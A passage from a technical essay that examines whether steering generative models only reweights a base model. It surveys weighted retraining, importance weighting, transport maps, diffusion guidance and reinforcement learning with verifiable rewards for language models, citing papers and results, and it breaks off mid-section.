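| Design by adaptive sampling | probability that x passes the threshold |
| Reward-weighted regression | proportional to exp(50 × predicted score) |
| Cross-entropy method, as used in the comparison | 1 if x is likely enough to be an improvement, otherwise 0 |

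### Why the predictor fails where there are no data

The anchor is useful because a predictor's scores are unreliable far from its training examples. A network trained on dim proteins still outputs a value for a very different protein, but that value depends more on the network's architecture and training than on any measurement. Selecting for high scores then favours candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 900 that resemble its training data and 1 for the other 100. The highest score among the 900 will be about 0.3 too high, and the highest among the 100 about 2.5 too high. A search for the highest score will therefore almost always choose an unfamiliar candidate. In a refitting loop, the next model then generates more candidates like it.

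Brookes and colleagues first showed the problem in one dimension. They trained one oracle on data from only half the range. Its predictions kept rising where the true value fell towards zero, so the oracle's maximum was a poor choice. The conditioned distribution put little probability in that region and peaked at a point with a higher true value.

Their larger test used measurements of about 34,000 fluorescent proteins. To score any new sequence, they fitted a separate statistical model to these measurements and treated its output as the true value. They then trained three oracles (a single network, an ensemble of five and an ensemble of 20) on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth, so that the search had to go beyond the oracles' training data. All three were severely biased on the brighter proteins, so averaging more networks did not solve the problem.

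Each sampling method could draw 10,000 sequences per run. The three competing methods in the table moved into regions where the oracle's scores were high but the true values were low. Brookes and colleagues found that conditioning by adaptive sampling reached the highest true brightness, and that its sequences with higher predicted scores also had higher true brightness. The comparison averaged only three runs for each oracle and was entirely simulated, with no proteins made. Anchoring to p₀ can also be a handicap, because an accurate oracle might correctly give a high score to a sequence that is very unlikely under p₀.

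### Retraining on measured results

A designer who can measure new candidates doesn't have to trust a predictor everywhere. In directed evolution, a laboratory method from the early 1990s, biologists make random variants of a protein, measure them, keep the best and repeat. Mutation produces the new variants, and selection only decides which ones survive. In a refitting loop, the new candidates come from the model's generalisation instead of mutation.

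Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, combined refitting with measurement. They used variational autoencoders, which turn a short list of numbers, called a latent point, into an output such as a molecule. An optimiser searches for a latent point whose output scores highly. Most of the usable latent points produce outputs that resemble the training data, and points further out often give poor or invalid ones. If the model stays fixed, even a perfect optimiser may therefore find nothing much better than the best training example.

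Their remedy, weighted retraining, scores each new output with the true objective, adds it to the data, and periodically retrains the model with weights based on rank:

w(x) ∝ 1 / (kN + rank(x))

N is the number of examples, and the best example has rank 0. A large k makes the weights nearly equal, and k = 0 puts all the weight on the best example. At k = 0.001, the value used for molecules, the top 1% of examples get about 35% of the total weight, and the best example counts about 145 times as much as it would under equal weights. A few good new molecules can therefore change a model trained on a quarter of a million others.

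In a simple demonstration, the training images were squares of at most 400 black pixels on a grid of 4,096, and the goal was to make as many pixels black as possible. Weighted retraining produced shapes much larger than any training square, so they were outside the support of the training distribution.

The main test was to find molecules with a high penalised logP, a score computed from how a molecule divides between oil and water, minus penalties for structures that are hard to make. Each run could evaluate 500 new molecules, and the table gives the median of the best scores from five runs.

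| Procedure | Best score |
|---|---|
| Fixed model, equal weights | 5.65 |
| Weighted training once, no retraining | 5.95 |
| Weighted training, repeated with the new molecules | 21.20 |

Reweighting alone had very little effect. The large gain came from adding new molecules to the training data and using the weights to increase their influence. The best single run reached 27.84. The highest score that Tripp and colleagues knew of from an earlier machine-learning method was 11.84, with at least 5,000 evaluations, while a more specialised chemical method had reached 18.39 with only 100. Versions of the cross-entropy method did worse than weighted retraining even with ten times as many evaluations. Tripp and colleagues attribute this to those versions' all-or-nothing weights and lack of an optimiser.

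These scores show that the loop left its training distribution, but not that it found useful drugs. The best molecules were all extremely large, and larger molecules tend to score higher on this measure. The loop reached a region where the score no longer measures what chemists want it to, which can happen even when every score is computed exactly.

### The same weights before and after training

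Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Fidelity and Diversity of Deep Generative Models via Pseudo Density*, tried the same kind of weights on a fixed model's outputs and on training images. They used an image's distance to similar real images to estimate how typical it is. Images above a chosen threshold got a weight w, and the rest got a weight of 1. They applied the weights to a fixed model's outputs by rejection sampling. With w = 33, the sampler keeps every typical image and one in 33 of the others. To refit the model, they trained it further for a short period on real images chosen using the weights.

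Both approaches traded precision against recall. For StyleGAN2, a model of faces, further training with w = 33 raised precision from 0.685 to 0.811 and lowered recall from 0.493 to 0.387. With w = 0.03, which favours unusual images, recall rose to 0.564 and precision fell to 0.558. The strong weights made the generated images match real photographs much less closely overall. Training with w = 33 raised the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, from 2.79 to 36.24, while a mild weight of 0.5 lowered it slightly to 2.60.

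The rise in recall does not prove that the retrained model gained new kinds of faces, since producing the same unusual faces more often could also raise recall. The practical difference between retraining and rejection sampling is compute, since retraining happens once and rejection sampling discards images every time somebody uses the model.

### When the weights make no difference

Refitting can also fail in the opposite way, when the weights have little lasting effect on the new model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted the classes by ratios from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most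 of this effect had disappeared.

The networks also labelled individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same weighting but different random starting points. The comparison isn't quite even, because each weighted model's label was a majority vote of nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases.

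Weights matter when a model can't fit every training example, because they determine which errors count most. A straight line fitted to a curve must miss some points, and giving some points more weight moves the line closer to them. A large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others.

For example, suppose a model has three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, all starting at zero. One training example requires a = 1 and another requires b + c = 2. Gradient descent always changes b and c by equal amounts, so it ends at a = b = c = 1. If the first example has 100 times the weight, a reaches 1 sooner, but the end point is the same.

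Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a general version of this for models that predict a number and minimise squared error. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same model under these conditions:

- The model has enough parameters to fit every example, and the examples' features are linearly independent.
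- Both start from the same point and use a small enough learning rate.
- The weights may change during training, but each settles at a value above zero.
- Training continues until the error on the training examples vanishes.

The proof for neural networks covers fully connected ones, and the difference between the two predictions shrinks to zero as the layers become infinitely wide. The paper also shows that regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, doesn't restore the effect of reweighting unless it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues illustrated the linear case with only six images of handwritten digits, where three ways of weighting led to the same parameters.

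The argument is different for classifiers, because their usual loss never quite reaches zero. Once a classifier separates the classes, training keeps enlarging its parameters, and the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss. For linear models, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the examples are and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops this idea into a theory of how the weights lose their effect. In practice, training rarely continues long enough to reach this limit. According to the research summarised in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the effect of weights after a finite amount of training depends on how they change the margin and how well they balance the two distributions. Byrd and Lipton found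 that part of the effect was restored by penalising large parameters and by batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it.

These results do not carry over directly to generative models. A classifier can be right about every example at once, but a generative model's probabilities must add up to one, so giving more probability to some examples leaves less for the rest. Suppose two texts have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The model that minimises the weighted log-loss gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, however many parameters it has. A language model that learns one answer for each question is closer to the classifier, because it can raise the probability of each answer without lowering the probabilities of the answers to other questions.

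The theorem also doesn't cover weights of exactly zero. The loop that keeps the top tenth removes the other examples completely, so the model isn't trained to fit them. The Gaussian in that loop also falls outside the theorem because it has only two parameters and cannot fit every example.

### When the test data go beyond the training data

Even lasting weights cannot tell a model about cases that its examples leave out. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four relations between the support of the training data and that of the test data, the cases on which the model will have to perform. Here they are for a valley with dry days, showers and heavy rain:

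| Case | Relation | Weather in the test town | Weighted loss equals test loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | The supports match | Dry, showers, heavy rain | Yes |
| ii | The training support is wider | Showers, heavy rain | Yes |
| iii | The test support is wider | Dry, showers, heavy rain, snow | No |
| iv | They overlap in part | Showers, heavy rain, snow | No |

In the last two cases, the weighted loss is always too low because mistakes on snowy days add nothing to it. The plain estimator has the same gap, but here it affects the loss that training minimises.

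A model may still do well on the missing cases by luck. Fang and colleagues give an example with four squares in a two-by-two grid. The training points come from the two squares on the left, red on top and blue below, and the test points come from all four. If the right side has the same pattern, a classifier that extends the boundary straight across is correct everywhere. If the colours on the right are reversed, the same classifier is correct half the time, no better than guessing. The training data and the correct weights are the same in both versions.

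Their solution requires a small set of labelled examples from the test distribution, called validation data. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that a set of examples occupies, marks each validation example as inside or outside the training support. If α is the share inside, the new training objective is

α × (weighted loss on the training data) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the validation examples outside)

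The quantity 1 − α estimates the uncovered mass. The method uses weights where they are valid, and it uses real examples elsewhere. In cases i and ii, α is one and the method becomes ordinary importance weighting.

One test was to tell odd digits from even ones. The training images showed only the digits 0 to 3, but the test images showed all ten. The validation set had two images of each digit, so 8 of its 20 images were inside the training support and α was 0.4. The table gives the percentage of test images each approach got right in this test and two others.

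| Training data | Test data | Validation data only | Ordinary weighting | Pretraining, then validation data | Split method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | Digits 0 to 9 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 88.3 | 95.2 |
| Red digits | Red, green and blue digits | 31.2 | 39.5 | 80.4 | 93.9 |
| Two kinds of object in each of 20 groups | All five kinds in each group | 28.6 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 59.7 |

In the digit test, most of the gain came from twelve images of unseen digits. The gain was much smaller for the groups of objects, where the validation set had 1,000 images. There, a competing method that trains the network to represent both sets of data alike did slightly better, at 60.9%.

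Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the validation data must follow the test distribution exactly, and that very small sets are not enough. Training and checking the model on the same few examples can also make the results look too good. It is hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs the method, because standard tests can detect that two distributions differ but not whether their supports do. For the valley model, the validation data would have to include some snowy days from the mountain town. If their temperatures were recorded, those days would also give the model evidence that snow does not fall at 15 °C.

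## Moving samples with guidance, Markov chains and transport maps

The argument's fourth premise is that steering a model amounts to reweighting it. But one can also change the output itself, during or after generation, instead of changing how much it counts.

Suppose a base model generates numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and the target is uniform between 2 and 3. No finite weights can produce the target from the model's samples, because the model has zero density between 2 and 3. But adding 2 to every sample gives the target exactly.

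Adding 2 is a simple transport map, a function that turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. In one dimension there is a general recipe for such a map:

T(x) = F_p⁻¹(F_q(x))

Here F_q(x) is the share of the base model's outputs that are at most x, and F_p is the same function for the target. The map sends each percentile of the model's outputs to the same percentile of the target. If the target's density is 2(y − 2) between 2 and 3, then F_p(y) = (y − 2)² on that range and the map is T(x) = 2 + √x. It moves 0.25 to 2.5, and a quarter of the target lies below 2.5. Building the map requires the target's percentiles, or enough examples from the target to estimate them.

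A Markov chain moves a sample in many random steps. In the Metropolis algorithm, each step proposes a new point x′ near the current point x and accepts it with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)), where p is the target density. Suppose the target is uniform on the range from 2 to 3 and the chain starts at 0.5. The ratio is undefined there because the target density is zero, so we have the chain accept any move into the range and reject all others. If the proposed steps have a standard deviation of 1, the chain has a 6% chance of entering the range at each step and a 99.8% chance of entering within 100 steps. It then moves around inside the range and becomes uniformly distributed there. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would in practice never enter, because it would need a jump of at least 15 standard deviations.

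Small steps work if the target has tails. For a normal target with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.2, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the density by about 130, so the chain accepts the move. A Langevin step also uses the slope of the target:

x′ = x + h · s(x) + √(2h) · z

where s is the target's score (the gradient of its log-density), h is the step size and z is standard normal noise. At 0.5 the score is 50, so with h = 0.01 the first step moves the sample 0.5 to the right on average. After ten steps the average position is about 2.39.

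| Method | What it needs from the target | Can it get from 0–1 to 2–3? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The ratio p/q at the model's own outputs | No |
| Transport map | Percentiles, or examples to estimate them | Yes |
| Metropolis steps | The ratio of the target's densities at any two points | Yes, with large steps or a target with tails |
| Langevin steps | The target's score at every point on the way | Yes, if the target has tails |

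The last three methods all use information about the target in regions where the base model generates nothing. Without it, moving the samples does not extend the model into those regions. If the target is a reweighted base model, with density proportional to w(x)q(x), where q is the base model's density, the Metropolis rule rejects every move to a point where q is zero. The chain can save a lot of computation, as in annealing, but it samples from a distribution that reweighting could also produce.

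### How guidance steers a diffusion model

People who steer a generative model by moving its samples mostly work with diffusion models. The sampler usually follows the learned score for hundreds of small steps (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of Diffusion Models*). Some samplers, such as DDIM, are deterministic after the initial noise, while others, such as DDPM, add a little fresh noise at every step.

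Guidance adds a push towards a label c, such as "cat". Let q_t(x) be the density of the model's outputs after adding noise of level t, and let P_t(c | x) be the probability that the noisy image x came from a cat picture. The sampler follows

∇ log q_t(x) + γ ∇ log P_t(c | x)

where γ is the guidance strength. By Bayes' rule, this equals

(1 − γ) ∇ log q_t(x) + γ ∇ log q_t(x | c)

The first form needs a classifier that works on noisy images. The second, called classifier-free guidance, needs only the diffusion model's scores with and without the label. Setting γ = 0 ignores the label, and γ = 1 samples from the model's distribution of cats. People often set γ above 1 to make the images match the label better. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) mentions reduced diversity and oversaturated colours as side effects.

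Since the score points from a noisy image towards the average of the clean images that could have produced it, we can also write guidance in terms of averages. Let m be the average over all those clean images and m_c the average over the cats among them. At each step, the guided sampler heads for

m_c + (γ − 1)(m_c − m)

With γ above 1, it aims past the average cat, in the direction that distinguishes cats from other images.

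### Why strong guidance misses the tilted distribution

Guidance was originally motivated as a reweighting of q(x). Multiplying q(x) by P(c | x)^γ and rescaling gives an exponential tilt with reward log P(c | x) and strength γ. If guidance sampled from this tilted distribution, it would fit the fourth premise and could not leave the base model's support.

For γ above 1 it generally does not. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, explain that the sampler needs the score of the tilted distribution after adding noise, whereas guidance adds noise first and tilts afterwards. The order matters. The correct push towards the tilted distribution is the gradient of

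log E[P(c | x₀)^γ | x]

where x₀ is the unknown clean image behind the noisy image x. Guidance uses the gradient of log (E[P(c | x₀) | x])^γ instead. One is the average of a power and the other is the power of an average, and they agree when γ = 1.

For example, suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a particular cat or a particular dog, and γ = 3. The average of the cubes is (1³ + 0³)/2 = 0.5, while the cube of the average is 0.5³ = 0.125. An image that must have come from a cat gets 1 either way. Guidance uses the cube of the average, so it gives the ambiguous image one eighth of the clear image's weight instead of half.

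Chidambaram and colleagues use the same kind of case to show that guidance differs from tilting. If no image could belong to both classes, P(c | x) is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. The tilted distribution is therefore the model's ordinary distribution of cats for every positive γ. But as γ rises, guided samples gather at the edge of the class furthest from the other class, even though the classifier assigns the same probability to every point in the class.

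In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed that neither DDIM nor DDPM with guidance generates the tilted distribution, and that the two samplers respond to guidance differently. They also proved that, in the limit of small steps, guided DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, is equivalent to alternating an ordinary denoising step for the label with a Langevin step towards a tilted version of the current noisy distribution. Guidance therefore includes the same kind of Markov chain step that moved samples from 0.5 to 2.5 above.

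*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which we can compare the two distributions exactly. With the label, the model's outputs form two bell curves with means −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1. Without the label, they form a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unlabelled model is deliberately crude because unlabelled image models tend to produce worse images than labelled ones. The table follows from the paper's formula with γ = 3 and shows the positive half of the outputs, which the negative half mirrors.

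| Distribution | Median | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the label, γ = 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Tilted distribution, γ = 3 | 9.0 | 7.0 to 11.0 |
| Guided samples, γ = 3 | 8.1 | 5.2 to 10.5 |

Guidance multiplies the distance of each mean from the centre by γ, so a distance of 3 becomes 9. It also widens each bell curve, and then favours outputs close to the one the sampler would produce from an initial noise of zero. Here that output is 0, so both halves are weighted towards the centre. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image models, where they appear as exaggerated class features and a limited loss of variety.

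Every density in this example is positive everywhere, so no sample leaves the support. But half of the guided outputs on the positive side are above 8.1, while only about one in six million of the labelled model's positive outputs is that high. Someone reweighting the labelled model's finished outputs would therefore need millions of draws to find one.

### Importance sampling inside the sampler

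A diffusion sampler can also aim at the reweighted distribution itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling via Score-based Generative Models*, take a base density q and a weight function w, and try to generate samples with density proportional to w(x)q(x) without any further training. The noisy version of this target has the score

∇ log q_t(x) + ∇ log E[w(x₀) | x]

The first term is the score the model has already learned. The second is exact but takes a lot of computation, because it requires averaging the weight over all the clean outputs that could have produced each noisy one. Kim and colleagues replace this average with the weight of the average clean output, w(E[x₀ | x]). The average clean output can be computed from the model's score.

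A model that outputs only −1 and 1, with equal probability, shows how much the replacement matters. With the weight w(x) = 3^(x+1), these outputs have weights 1 and 9. At noise level σ = 1, a noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from either output. The exact push towards 1 is then 0.8, while the approximate push is 1.1. As the noise falls, one of the two outputs becomes nearly certain, and the average weight approaches the weight of the average output.

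*Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models*, a later paper from Kim's group, proves that under smoothness conditions the error is bounded by terms that shrink as the noise falls. The main term is the spread of the clean outputs that fit the noisy one. The method therefore keeps the push weak in the early, noisy steps and brings it to full strength near the end. The paper reports that the method ran 1.2 to 4.7 times as fast as existing methods and matched or beat their results, in tests that included the image model Stable Diffusion XL.

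Both papers assume that the weight is always above some positive constant, so the target has the same support as the base model. The sampler moves its samples only to reach a distribution that weighted finished samples could also represent with enough draws, but moving them can take far fewer draws. For the shift of one standard deviation in each of 100 dimensions, weighting finished samples took about 5 × 10²¹ draws. In that example the logarithm of the weight is linear in x, so the approximation gives the exact push and every run of the sampler produces one usable sample.

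That calculation assumes an exact score. The squares of the 100 numbers in a typical output of the base model add up to about 100, give or take 14, but after the shift they add up to about 200. A network trained on the base model's outputs would have seen practically no such points, so it would have to extrapolate the score there. The sampler is no longer limited by sample size, but it needs accurate scores where training data are scarce.

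### When guided samples leave the support

The formula for the guided sampler's target shows how it can overshoot. For example, two classes might have outputs very close to −1 and 1, with guidance towards the class at 1. If the current noisy value came from the other class with probability ζ, the overall average m is 1 − 2ζ and the sampler's target is 1 + 2(γ − 1)ζ, which is greater than 1 when γ > 1 and ζ > 0.

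| Chance that the noisy value came from the other class | Aim, γ = 1 | Aim, γ = 3 | Aim, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Early in sampling, when the class is still uncertain, strong guidance pushes samples toward a point far beyond 1. As the noise falls and the class becomes clear, that point moves back to 1.

Chidambaram and colleagues analysed this for two classes that occupy separate intervals, one to the left of zero and one to the right, with exact scores and a deterministic sampler. Under strong guidance, the sample moves past the outer edge of its class and then comes back, usually ending just inside that edge. The band in which it ends gets narrower as γ rises, but the bound on its width only halves when γ − 1 goes from 10 to 10,000. Two overlapping bell curves with means −1 and 1 have no such edge.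 Nearly all samples then end beyond √(γ − 1), so their endpoints move further out as γ increases.

Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, proved that samples return to the support in any number of dimensions. They assume that:

- The data are a mixture of classes, and each class occupies its own closed, bounded and convex region with some interior.
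- The regions do not overlap.
- The class that guidance aims for has positive probability, and its density never falls below some positive number inside its region.
- The sampler has the exact scores.

Then for every γ ≥ 1 and every starting point, the distance between the sample and the target region shrinks to zero as sampling finishes. This holds for the deterministic sampler, and with probability one for the sampler that adds noise. It also holds for the discrete-step samplers used in practice, provided the steps are small enough.

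In the proof, the target class pulls the sample towards a point inside its region, and when γ is above 1 the other classes push the sample away from theirs. Near the end of sampling, the pull is stronger. The proof relies on convexity because the sample is moved towards averages of possible outputs, and the average of points in a convex region always lies in that region. For a ring-shaped class, the average could fall in the hole. In simulations with non-convex regions, the samples still ended in the target region, and Cao and colleagues conjecture that the theorem extends to such cases.

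If the guided samples have a density under these conditions, dividing it by the base model's density gives a finite weight at each output. The guided distribution is then still a reweighting of the base model, but with an unknown weight instead of the intended P(c | x)^γ.

Real guided images do become implausible at high γ. Cao and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned score or to steps that are too large, and not to guidance itself. Strong guidance makes both problems worse. The step size that their proof requires may shrink as γ rises. If the network's estimate of m_c is off by e_c and its estimate of m is off by e, the sampler's aim is off by

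γe_c − (γ − 1)e

The two errors mostly cancel if they are similar, but with γ = 5, errors of 0.02 and −0.02 put the aim off by 0.18. If those errors persist to the end of sampling, so does the displacement.

For any average score error above zero, however small, Chidambaram and colleagues construct two classes and a pair of slightly wrong scores for which sufficiently strong guidance provably moves samples outside the support with high probability. Better training barely raises the guidance strength at which this happens. The threshold in the theorem grows roughly as √(log log(1/ε)), where ε is the average squared error of the scores, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ less than doubles it.

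This is possible because ε averages the error over noisy versions of the training data. When strong guidance pushes a sample past the edge of the support, it enters a region that barely contributes to this average, so the score there can be badly wrong while ε stays small. Cao and colleagues name this mismatch between where the error is measured and where guided samples go as the main obstacle to extending their theorem to learned scores. Their result tolerates errors that are small at every point, but ordinary training does not guarantee that. Chidambaram and colleagues chose the classes and errors in their theorem to cause the failure, so we can't infer from it how often trained networks fail this way. In practice, they suggest using the largest γ for which samples do not swing out of the support and back.

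### Asking for a higher reward

Guidance can follow the gradient of a reward instead of a label. The reward usually comes from another trained network, which adds a second source of error.

In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) study what happens as the requested reward increases. They start with many unlabelled examples and a few with measured rewards. A model trained on the measured examples predicts the rewards of the others. They then train a diffusion model on the examples and their predicted rewards, and generate samples conditioned on a target reward *a*.

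In their theory, the data fill a flat surface with d dimensions inside a larger space with D dimensions. The true reward rises in a straight line along one direction in the surface. Outputs off the surface incur a penalty, as Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, state more explicitly in the journal version. Such a penalty is realistic for proteins, for example, where a design that breaks the usual rules of biology is often unstable. The gap between the requested reward and the average true reward is at most the sum of three terms:

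- Error in the estimated reward. It falls as the number of measured examples grows.
- Error in the generated distribution along the surface. It grows as the request moves away from the training data.
- The penalty for leaving the surface.

In a special case, the bound on the second term grows in proportion to the request, a, while a is below d, and with the square of a beyond that. With d = 16, doubling a from 8 to 16 doubles this bound, and doubling it again to 32 quadruples it. The bound on the average distance from the surface also rises with a.

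Yuan and colleagues simulated this with d = 16 and D = 64. When the requested reward was modest, the average true reward rose almost in step with it. Beyond a certain point, requesting a higher reward produced a lower average true reward, and the samples moved further from the surface and from the training distribution. Part of this fall follows from the set-up, because the true reward includes a penalty for leaving the surface.

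They repeated the exercise with the image model Stable Diffusion, using gradient guidance. The true reward came from an image network with a randomly chosen final layer, which happened to favour colourful natural scenes. A second network learned to predict this reward from small labelled photographs and then guided the image model. Requesting higher rewards produced images with higher predicted rewards and more vivid colours, but the gap between predicted and true reward widened and the images deteriorated.

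Nguyen and colleagues found a worse version of this problem in drug design. They guided a diffusion model of molecules towards strong predicted binding to four proteins and towards regions where the model's density is low. To count as a novel hit, a molecule had to differ clearly from every training molecule, resemble known drugs, be reasonably easy to make, and get a better docking score than the median known active molecule. The docking score is a simulated measure of how well the molecule fits the protein. The table gives the percentage of generated molecules that were novel hits, averaged over three runs.

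| Protein | Unguided diffusion model | Guidance without correction | Guidance with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fa7 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| 5ht1b | 4.67 | 0.03 | 22.69 |
| Jak2 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 9.17 |
| Parp1 | 1.93 | 0.67 | 8.78 |

Without correction, guidance did worse than no guidance. The reward network greatly overestimated the rewards of the molecules it was steering towards, which Nguyen and colleagues call reward overestimation, and many of those molecules were unlike drugs and hard to make. The same failure misled protein designers whose predictors were trained only on dim proteins, but here it happens during sampling.

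Their correction applies a small transport map at each sampling step. They estimate the clean molecules from a batch of noisy ones, then use the diffusion model's score to move these estimates towards plausible molecules, while a repulsive force keeps the estimates apart. Finally, they add the noise back and apply the reward gradient. The reward network therefore evaluates molecules closer to those it was trained on. The correction took 85% more computing time in the molecule experiments. An earlier method that uses a classifier for guidance also did far better than uncorrected guidance, and it matched the corrected method on Jak2.

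### Control or error

Samples can leave the support through control or error, depending on what determines where they end up. When someone adds 2 to every output because the target lies between 2 and 3, knowledge of the target determines the destination. In Chidambaram's constructed case, mistakes in the score determine it, and a different network trained on the same data could send the samples somewhere else.

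One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the samples would still go there if the scores were exact. Under the conditions in Cao's theorem, they would return to the target region, so any exit is an error. In Pfrommer's example, exact scores still move samples from 3 to about 8, so the movement is a real effect of γ, which the user has chosen in order to exaggerate whatever distinguishes the labelled outputs from the unlabelled ones. But neither set of outputs contains evidence about whether values near 8 are good, and exact scores would not add any.

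Yuan and colleagues could see where the true reward peaked because they had defined that reward themselves. A designer with only the predicted reward would see it keep rising past that point, so she would have to make and test some outputs to find out when to stop.

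## Reinforcement learning of language models as reweighting

Developers steer language models largely by training them further. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on mathematics problems, coding tasks and other questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, the program marks each one right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), and an algorithm adjusts the network to make right answers more likely. The argument's fourth premise is that this training only reweights answers that the base model could already give.

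### The ideal result is a tilted base model

Let q(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y to some question, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π‖q)

A large β means a weak penalty. To find the maximum, start from the exponential tilt

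π*(y) = q(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = (1/β) · [log(π*(y)/q(y)) + log Z]. If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms containing q cancel:

J(π) = (1/β) · [log Z − KL(π‖π*)]

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the tilted base model, which has zero probability wherever the base model does.

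For example, suppose all the correct answers to a question have a combined probability c of 10⁻⁴ under the base model. After tilting, their probability is

e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

To raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.0001 to 0.5, e^β, the weight of a correct answer relative to a wrong one, must be 9,999. After normalising, each correct answer is 5,000 times as likely as before and each wrong answer is about half as likely. As β goes to infinity, the tilted model approaches Dymetman's filtered model, which produces only correct answers.

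The formula assumes that the algorithm can adjust every answer's probability directly, but in practice it works from samples. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It draws a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

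In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to the update. With c = 10⁻⁴, only 0.16% of groups contain a correct answer, so training would have to visit the question about 625 times on average to get one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the questions that most require new reasoning therefore provide no signal.

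### Two versions of *The Invisible Leash*

The July 2025 version of this paper by Wu and colleagues presented the argument from zero density as a theorem about RLVR. If the base model gives a correct answer probability zero, training can never discover it. In the proof, the model never samples such an answer, so the answer contributes nothing to the update and its probability stays at zero. But the last step holds only if an answer's probability changes only when the model samples that answer. In a neural network, updates from other answers can change it too.

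That version already acknowledged that a softmax leaves no exact zeros, and it included a second theorem for answers with very small probabilities. If the trained model's KL divergence from the base model is at most δ, and there is no added exploration, the next update can give such an answer a probability of at most

e^β · (τ + √(2δ))

where τ is the cutoff below which an answer counts as rare. This is a weak limit. Even with δ = 0.01, it allows a probability of 14% or more, however rare the answer was at first.

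The revised version, in a copy from October 2026, relies more on measurement. It defines empirical support as the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples. The July version defined it as the individual answers with a probability above a cutoff such as 10⁻⁴, which long solutions almost never reach. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the base model's answers averaged 5,700 tokens, with an average uncertainty of 0.42 nats per token. A typical complete answer therefore has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁴⁰, even for questions the model usually gets right. Counting questions avoids this problem because it combines the probabilities of all the correct answers to a question.

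If a model fails a question in all 8,192 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt, so the failures do not prove that the model cannot answer it.

The main comparison is between a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and ProRL-1.5B-v2, which Nvidia made from it with an unusually long course of RLVR. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model had missed but missed 175 that the base model had solved. The revised paper also reports results for other pairs of models:

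| Trained model | Most samples per question | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 8,192 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 4,096 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 4,096 | 16 | 23 |
| OVR-7B, questions with images | 8,192 | 3 | 4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256 | 83 | 104 |

Some of these changes would occur even without training. If a model's chance of solving a question is 1 in 8,192 per attempt, then nearly half the time, one of two separate runs of 8,192 attempts will solve it and the other won't. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain 16 against 23 and 83 against 104, but 48 against 175 is much too uneven.

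Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles generated by programs, shows how the two models compare as the number of attempts grows:

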